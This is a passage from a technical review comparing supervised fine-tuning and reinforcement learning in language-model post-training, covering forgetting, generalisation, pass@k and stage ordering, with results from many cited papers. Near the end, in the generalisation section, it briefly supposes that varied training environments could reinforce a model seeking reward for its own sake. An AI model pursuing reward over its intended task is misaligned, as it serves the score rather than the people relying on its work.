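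The difference in results must therefore come from departures from this average. One is sampling noise. Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with probability 0.5, so the model never gets it wrong. Training on correct rollouts still reinforces whichever answer comes up. These updates average to zero but don't cancel in any one run, so the policy drifts away from an even split and loses variety. Training on incorrect rollouts makes no updates in this case, and neither does GRPO. The base model already solved 63% of MATH test problems on the first attempt, so this situation was probably common.

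On very hard questions the comparison reverses. If every rollout fails, training on correct rollouts does nothing, while penalising failures moves the policy at random. Negative-only training may therefore need a capable base model to succeed. Zhu and colleagues recommend their reweighted method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen models.

Updating the policy several times per batch also breaks the equality, because later updates used rollouts from a slightly older policy. Averaging over tokens breaks it too if wrong answers tend to be longer or shorter than right ones.

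When rollouts come from the current policy, positive and negative examples train it toward the same goal and differ mainly in noise and side effects. The identity above fails for demonstrations because they come from a fixed dataset, which does not follow the policy's own distribution.

### How negative updates act during training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, asked whether negative updates steer a model towards particular answers over a whole training run. They collected the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculated whether a small step from earlier checkpoints, along the positive or the negative part of the gradient, would make those answers more likely.

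| Method | Positive updates | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, which uses only answers to avoid | None | Towards the final answers throughout |
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Towards the final answers | No clear effect |
| DPO, related but new prompts | Towards them early, away later | Away from them early, towards them later |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards the final answers | Away from the final answers |

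The result with NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), a method for making models forget private or harmful material, agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account, in which penalties alone can lead a model to consistent alternatives. But the effect did not carry over to GRPO, where the negative updates mostly offset the positive ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates keep the model exploring instead of settling on the outputs it already produces most often.

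Moving away from the final answers need not be harmful. In the DPO runs on new prompts, Wang and colleagues removed either the negative updates early in training or the positive updates late in training, when each was moving the model away from the final answers. The win rate fell in both cases.

The GRPO result fits poorly with the idea that negative examples correct subtle flaws, since corrections should move the model towards its improved answers. The result also needs careful interpretation because, with right-or-wrong rewards and rollouts from the current policy, both parts of GRPO's gradient for a prompt point in the direction of $\nabla_\theta\,p$ on average, ignoring length. The positive part is proportional to $\nabla_\theta\log p$ and the negative part to $-\nabla_\theta\log(1-p)$. Steady opposition between them must come from something else, such as graded rewards, slightly outdated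 rollouts, or the different weights that the two parts give to easy and hard prompts. In PPO, the separate advantage for each token is another possible source. An experiment with exact right-or-wrong rewards and one update per batch would narrow down the cause.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the negative updates during training. The adjusted versions of DPO, PPO and GRPO achieved higher average test scores than the originals on preference, reasoning and tool-use tasks, over three runs each. For PPO and GRPO, some schedules weakened the negative updates and others strengthened them, so the results do not support a general rule that stronger negative updates are better. Each schedule also adds settings to tune, which gives the adjusted versions an advantage in the comparison.

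Negative updates on fixed data can also make training unstable, because nothing stops them from lowering a bad answer's log-probability indefinitely. NPO limits this by reducing the penalty once an answer is much less likely than under the reference policy. The weights on DPO's updates shrink similarly, but as likelihood displacement shows, the lost probability can still go to worse answers.

### Whether RL extends what a model can do

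The Pelican-VL report describes SFT as "widening the policy's distribution" and RL as refining skills locally. The best-known evidence for the claim about RL comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, RL-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts but worse when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly shifts probability towards rewarded outputs the base model could already produce.

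Suppose, for example, that the base model solves one question 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.5%.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 86% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model is better given 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

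Zhu and colleagues found this pattern for GRPO on MATH and AMC23, but not on AIME 2025, where pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 50.0%. That rise is one extra question out of 30, and AMC23's fall from 100% to 97.5% is one question out of 40. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model with more varied answers can therefore score higher without reasoning any better. MATH gives firmer evidence because it has many more questions, and GRPO lowered pass@256 there by 1.4 points.

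The same experiments show that the loss of range reported by Yue and colleagues is not inevitable in RL. Training on incorrect rollouts alone is also RL, and it kept pass@256 at or above the base model's on all three tests. The loss depends on which rollouts the trainer uses and how it weights them. The MaxRL results support this, since changing GRPO's weights let the model reach the same pass@k with far fewer samples.

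A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so with unlimited attempts even the base model would solve every problem. Ability therefore has to be defined for a given number of attempts. By that definition, RL extends the base model's range, rather than only keeping it, whenever it makes a solution that was too rare to find common enough to use.

Some results meet this standard. The method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues learned to solve mazes starting from a success rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a set of 256 attempts would include a success only 2.5% of the time. In DPPO's first RL phase, the number of VSI-Bench multiple-choice questions that the 7-billion-parameter model got wrong in all eight attempts fell from 800 to 500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a question 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of getting it wrong in all eight attempts.

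Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a second model, Qwen3-4B, shows why a higher pass@k may not mean new knowledge. The model can answer with or without an extended "thinking" mode, and they trained and tested it without that mode. Both GRPO and negative-only training raised its scores at every number of attempts. On MATH, GRPO reached a pass@1 of 93.9% and a pass@64 of 98.2%, but the untrained model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% in thinking mode. RL made an existing ability available under a different prompt, and a pass@k test of the untrained model without thinking would have missed that ability. Reinforcing only correct rollouts did not make it available.

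The claim that SFT widens the distribution needs as much qualification. SFT can teach a model new facts, as the experiments on DFT showed, but it also narrows the distribution when the demonstrations are alike. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues (2025) in which SFT reduced the variety of a model's answers and lowered pass@k, much as RL can. Mixing the weights of early and late checkpoints restored some of that variety.

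*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) shows how this can hurt results when RL follows. It compared SFT on repeated examples with SFT on more varied ones, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and seven mathematics benchmarks. The varied data gave a score 5% lower after SFT but 5.94% higher after GRPO, probably because RL can reinforce only what the model samples, and a model that has learned one way of solving each problem samples fewer alternatives. For a loop like DPPO's, accuracy after an SFT phase is therefore a poor guide to how much that phase has helped.

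## Forgetting, generalisation and the order of training stages

Practitioners often report that SFT makes a model forget more than RL does, that RL transfers better to new tasks, and that the order of the two stages matters. A shared objective would explain little of this even if its derivation were sound, because training on the same objective can produce different models. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and target 1. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at weights (0.5, 0.5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2, −1) if it starts from (3, 0). Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but for inputs 1 and 0 the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 2. SFT and RL usually also differ in their data, coefficients and step sizes.

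### How much each method forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can in simulation. For the language model, RL used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. SFT used mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers written by GPT-4o. Because learning rate and batch size affect how much a model forgets, the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the two methods' best scores on old tasks at each level of success on the new one.

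RL left performance on the old tasks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but reduced performance on the old ones, most sharply in mathematics. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost about the same amount of old-task performance when SFT trained them to high accuracy in chemistry.

*Retaining by Doing* found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT.

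| Model | Training | Gain after training on IFEval, MMLU, Countdown | Drop on other tasks, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2, 11.1, 25.5 | 27.8, 38.5, 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8, 8.6, 7.5 | 7.7, −0.1, −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4, 14.6, 60.4 | 3.4, −0.2, −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2, 9.4, 10.4 | 5.6, 14.6, 29.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7, 6.4, 11.9 | 2.9, −0.6, −0.1 |
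| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0, 8.4, 29.2 | 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 |

SFT also damaged ordinary conversation. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, while RL on the same task left it at 42.0%. A fall to exactly zero probably means the model had started answering everything in the style of the puzzle, not that it had lost all its conversational ability.

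### On-policy data and distance from the base model

Both papers attribute the difference to on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of training on wrong answers. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that trains only on correct answers sample from the current policy. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from wrong answers, use fixed data. Correct-only REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. Training on wrong answers, which Zhang and colleagues regard as RL's distinctive contribution, therefore made little difference to forgetting.

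*Retaining by Doing* also rules out the KL penalty and the group-based advantage as explanations for why GRPO forgets less than SFT. Removing the KL penalty barely changed the results, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE, which has no group-based advantage, usually learned less than GRPO but still forgot far less than SFT.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the effect of on-policy data to how far training moves the model from the base model. They measured the KL divergence from the base model to the trained model on the new task's prompts and found that it predicted forgetting on the old tasks. Their cleanest evidence comes from a small network that first learned to classify digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit, which meant that many different policies could be perfect. Regardless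 of the training method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

They then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. The SFT loss therefore did not cause the forgetting, which agrees with the earlier three-answer example.

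*Retaining by Doing* includes a similar test on language models, with a much worse result. Its Self-SFT method samples five answers per question from the base model and trains on the correct ones. A lemma in *RL's Razor* shows that the distribution of such answers is the always-correct policy closest to the base. Yet when the one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points under Self-SFT, 28.9 under SFT on the larger model's answers, and 0.3 under GRPO.

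The model cannot have reached that closest policy, because its measured KL divergence was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO. Five samples represent a distribution over long texts poorly, so two passes through them at a high learning rate probably fitted the model to their wording. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less. Generating new samples at the start of each pass worked better, matching or exceeding the target accuracy of SFT with little or no forgetting.

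Training on fresh samples also limits how far the policy moves. Once every sampled answer is correct, training only on correct answers is SFT on the model's own unfiltered output, so the updates average to zero. With a fixed dataset, updates keep changing the policy until it reproduces the dataset.

*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) proposes that tasks conflict less under RL because advantages shrink as the model improves. With right-or-wrong rewards and the success rate $p$ as the baseline, the average size of the advantage is $2p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.095 at $p = 0.95$. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the average size falls only from 1 to 0.44 over the same range. Shrinking advantages are unlikely to be the main reason that RL preserves old abilities, since correct-only REINFORCE gives every success a coefficient of 1 throughout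 training and still caused little forgetting.

Distance from the base model predicts forgetting imperfectly. Across the models, methods and tasks in *Retaining by Doing*, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. The one-billion-parameter Llama model lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL divergence of 70.6, but lost 26.2 points after SFT on IFEval, with a smaller divergence of 61.1. The same distance may therefore correspond to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism linking distance to forgetting.

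They do prove that policy gradient finds the closest always-correct policy if each round fits the reweighted samples almost exactly and the available policies form an exponential family. Neural networks generally do not meet the second condition, as they note. A single gradient step does not meet the first, which is why plain gradient ascent drifted away from the closest policy in the three-answer example. The theorem is therefore better read as an idealised description of what policy gradient tends to do.

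The tendency also depends on the task. *Retaining by Doing* simulated old and new tasks as two bell curves. A policy with only one bell curve forgot slightly more under reverse KL, the RL-like objective, than under forward KL, but a policy with a separate curve for the new task forgot less under reverse KL. When the new task lay far from anything the policy already produced, however, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

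### DPPO's opposite result

Zhang and colleagues found much more forgetting under RL than under SFT or DPPO. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on data about physical tasks and measured the drop on MMStar, a general test for models that read images. The score fell by 24.8 points after RL alone, 5.0 after SFT alone and 1.9 after DPPO.

Greater learning does not explain why RL forgot more. On the most likely reading of Zhang and colleagues' results, RL alone also scored lower than SFT alone on VSI-Bench, so a comparison at equal performance might look even worse for RL. The lack of a KL penalty would not be enough to explain the forgetting either, since Shenfeld and colleagues used none. But Zhang and colleagues do not report the penalty or the learning rate for the RL-only run, and too high a learning rate could have caused the forgetting.

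The SFT data may have protected the model from forgetting. DPPO's SFT phases include general video questions, which the team added for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether the SFT-only run also used them. If it did, the runs behind the 5.0 and the 24.8 differed in whether they included these questions, as well as in whether they used SFT or RL.

The demonstrations may also have been close to what the model would have written itself, since a newer model from the same Qwen family produced some of them. This can strongly affect forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B.

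DPPO's intermediate scores on MVBench, a general video benchmark, are the best clue. The base model scored 68.1, and the score was 68.0 after the first RL phase, which came before any SFT. It stayed between 67.8 and 68.3 through the other four phases. MVBench and MMStar may measure different abilities, but a short run of GRPO evidently did not damage everything outside the training tasks.

Something may therefore have gone wrong later in the RL-only run, after the point where DPPO would have stopped. One possible cause is a collapse like the one the team saw when it chose the data at random, and the model began to give answers without reasoning. If the RL-only model's output format changed in a similar way, the MMStar scorer might have marked correct answers as wrong. Rescoring the answers with a program that accepts more formats would test this, and measuring the MMStar score and the KL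 divergence throughout the run would show when the drop began.

The proposed objective predicts neither result, because it specifies what each phase maximises on its own data, and forgetting concerns prompts outside those data.

### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tests was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT did well under the old rule and poorly under the new one, while RL that started from an SFT checkpoint handled the change better. They found a similar contrast when they changed the images in visual tasks.

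Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure of SFT and looked for its cause, using the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their Sokoban models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a new prompt asked for numbers instead, the models never solved a puzzle. But with the same new prompt, the Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time when its answers were scored by the old commands. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instruction about which commands to use, which had never varied during training.

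They then kept the ordinary SFT loss and changed the data in two ways. They varied the prompts, using random words for the four moves and different values for the face cards, and they added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, faces 11–13 | Five cards |
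|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 35 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| With varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 33 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| With reasoning | 100 | 80 | 57 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| With both | 100 | 98 | 58 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 36 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts did resolve the failure on renamed commands, but on the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested, they raised accuracy only from 6% to 7%. Reasoning raised accuracy much more on that rule, perhaps because the new rule requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training.

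That reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a general method that RL helped to produce, but not that SFT could have found the method without RL. The RL baseline was also weak in one case, where the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

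In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) used the same card game and tracked accuracy under the changed rule. They identified how long SFT ran as the deciding factor.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. RL then recovered most of the lost accuracy, unless SFT had gone on too long. On this account, RL mainly repairs damage from SFT, and stopping SFT earlier would have avoided much of it.

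The Qwen result is weak evidence, however. All these percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 234, after rounding. If the test had 234 hands, Qwen lost six successes and then regained six, which could easily be chance. The Llama model's successes would have fallen from 41 to 21 and then risen to 36, a recovery of about 75% of the loss, although Jin and colleagues report 85%.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) studied SFT on long reasoning and found nearly the reverse of Jin and colleagues' curve. Performance on other subjects dipped at first and recovered with further training, so a short run could make SFT look worse than it was. Poor data hurt performance, and weaker models copied the wordiness of the reasoning instead of its method. When the reasoning was good, even demonstrations from a toy arithmetic game improved performance in other subjects. The difference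 may come from the data, since Jin and colleagues trained on a single game with a fixed rule.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple network after one update. With SFT, the network succeeds on new prompts that require solution methods common in the training data, but it gets at most half right when they require rare ones. For a size parameter $K$, common means a probability of at least $1/\log K$ and rare means at most $1/K$. With $K = 1{,}000$, these thresholds are 14% and 0.1%, and the theorem does not cover the range between them.

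*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reaches a compatible result in another theoretical model, in which RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those used in the demonstrations. RL has the advantage when a new task needs a strategy that was never demonstrated, but SFT can do better when the demonstrated strategy suits the task. One of the paper's SFT models outperformed its RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

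These results explain generalisation mainly by what the data cover. The same may be true of RL, whose data include its environments (the tasks and scoring rules it trains on). For a fixed amount of computing, more varied training might favour strategies that work across environments, including undesirable ones such as seeking reward for its own sake. For example, if 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 50 environments, a strategy that works in only one of them can be reinforced by 20 updates, while one that works in all of them can be reinforced by all 1,000. The preference objective takes the mix of data as given, so it cannot by itself predict which kind of strategy training will favour.

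### When one stage undoes the other

If SFT and RL maximised the same function on the same dataset, alternating them would be ordinary optimisation. Any small enough step by either method would increase the function's value, so neither would undo the other's gains.

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove that RL after SFT raises the SFT loss and that SFT after RL lowers the reward. The earlier example, in which three quarters of the demonstrations give the right answer, A, shows why.

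| Stage | Probability of A | SFT loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to its optimum | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.75 |
| RL, stopped early | 0.95 | 0.787 | 0.95 |
| SFT again | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.75 |

SFT had already minimised its loss here, so any change RL makes to the policy raises that loss. The conflict would disappear if every demonstration gave A.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes models that learned to negotiate a price. SFT taught them to hold out for good terms. The RL reward was zero for walking away and could be positive for a deal, so RL taught them to close deals. After both stages, the models were within two percentage points of the base model on most measures, and some of the smaller models sold below the lowest price they were supposed to accept. A reward that penalised bad deals might have removed the conflict between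 the stages without changing SFT.

DPPO seems to be a counterexample, since every phase improved the direct-answer scores on Where2Place, OmniSpatial and EmbSpatialBench. But the scores were less steady when the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step.

| After | Where2Place | VSI-Bench | COSMOS | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.6 | 30.3 | 51.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, loop 1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | 40.3 | 61.4 |
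| SFT, loop 1 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 49.5 | 70.0 |
| RL, loop 2 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 | 70.6 |
| SFT, loop 2 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| RL, loop 3 | 59.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 68.8 |

The model's COSMOS score fell 10.7 points in the first RL phase. The next SFT phase recovered most of that loss, but the Where2Place score fell 9.1 points. Of the 20 score changes from one phase to the next, four were losses, and the model still finished well ahead on three of the four benchmarks. These results do not contradict Niu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the SFT loss and the reward, because a benchmark score can improve while either of those gets worse. DPPO's stopping rule and its choice of SFT data may also limit how long the phases work against each other.

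### How much SFT before RL

Some SFT before RL is often necessary. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that when RL on search tasks started without SFT, fewer of the model's outputs had a valid format and more exceeded the length limit. DPPO could begin with RL, probably because its base models already followed instructions.

Too much SFT can leave RL with too little variation to learn from. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight rollouts contain only that answer. If it gives that answer 99% of the time, 92% of the groups do. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that heavily trained SFT checkpoints were overconfident in this way and gained less from RL than moderately trained ones. Their gradients during RL were larger but their parameters moved less, which could happen if successive gradients partly cancelled each other out.

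In two application papers, RL helped more when it started from a checkpoint taken before SFT was complete. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematics for wireless communication, got noticeably better accuracy by starting RL from an intermediate SFT checkpoint than from the final one. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) trained models to turn written problems into optimisation programs and started GRPO from eight SFT checkpoints. RL improved only three, all of them under-trained, and only slightly. Further SFT can still work better than RL after a brief SFT stage. When the same paper moved from such a stage on easy problems to harder ones, further SFT reached 37.5% and GRPO 28.6%.

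The content of SFT matters as well as its length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on synthetic problems in which RL generalised well after SFT on separate basic skills, but poorly after SFT on complete solutions. Apparently, the model could combine the separate skills in new ways during RL.

### Training with both at once

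Mixing SFT and RL in a single stage avoids having to choose when to switch between them. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *SRFT* on the grounds that SFT shifts the policy broadly while RL makes selective changes. They use the entropy of the model's outputs to guide the mixture. Hybrid Post-Training also beat SFT followed by GRPO in the mathematics tests described earlier. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which is closer to DPPO and interleaves RL with SFT on the hardest questions.

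Sequential training is not always inferior. In *ACLArena*, it did well across several kinds of agent task. The alternative SDFT raised a search score from 25.0 to 38.0 but lowered instruction following from 84.8 to 53.6. Results may differ for models that read images. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* found that SFT on long reasoning helped such models with hard questions but made them wordier and worse at easy ones, while RL promoted brevity and generalisation.

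Hybrid Post-Training's lead also combines the effects of two changes, mixing the losses and assigning each question to the loss that suits it. DPPO likewise both selects its data and alternates between SFT and RL. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with SFT alone, RL alone and the same cycle on random data. They did not test a run that shuffled all of DPPO's selected SFT and RL data into a single stage, which would show how much the alternation contributes.
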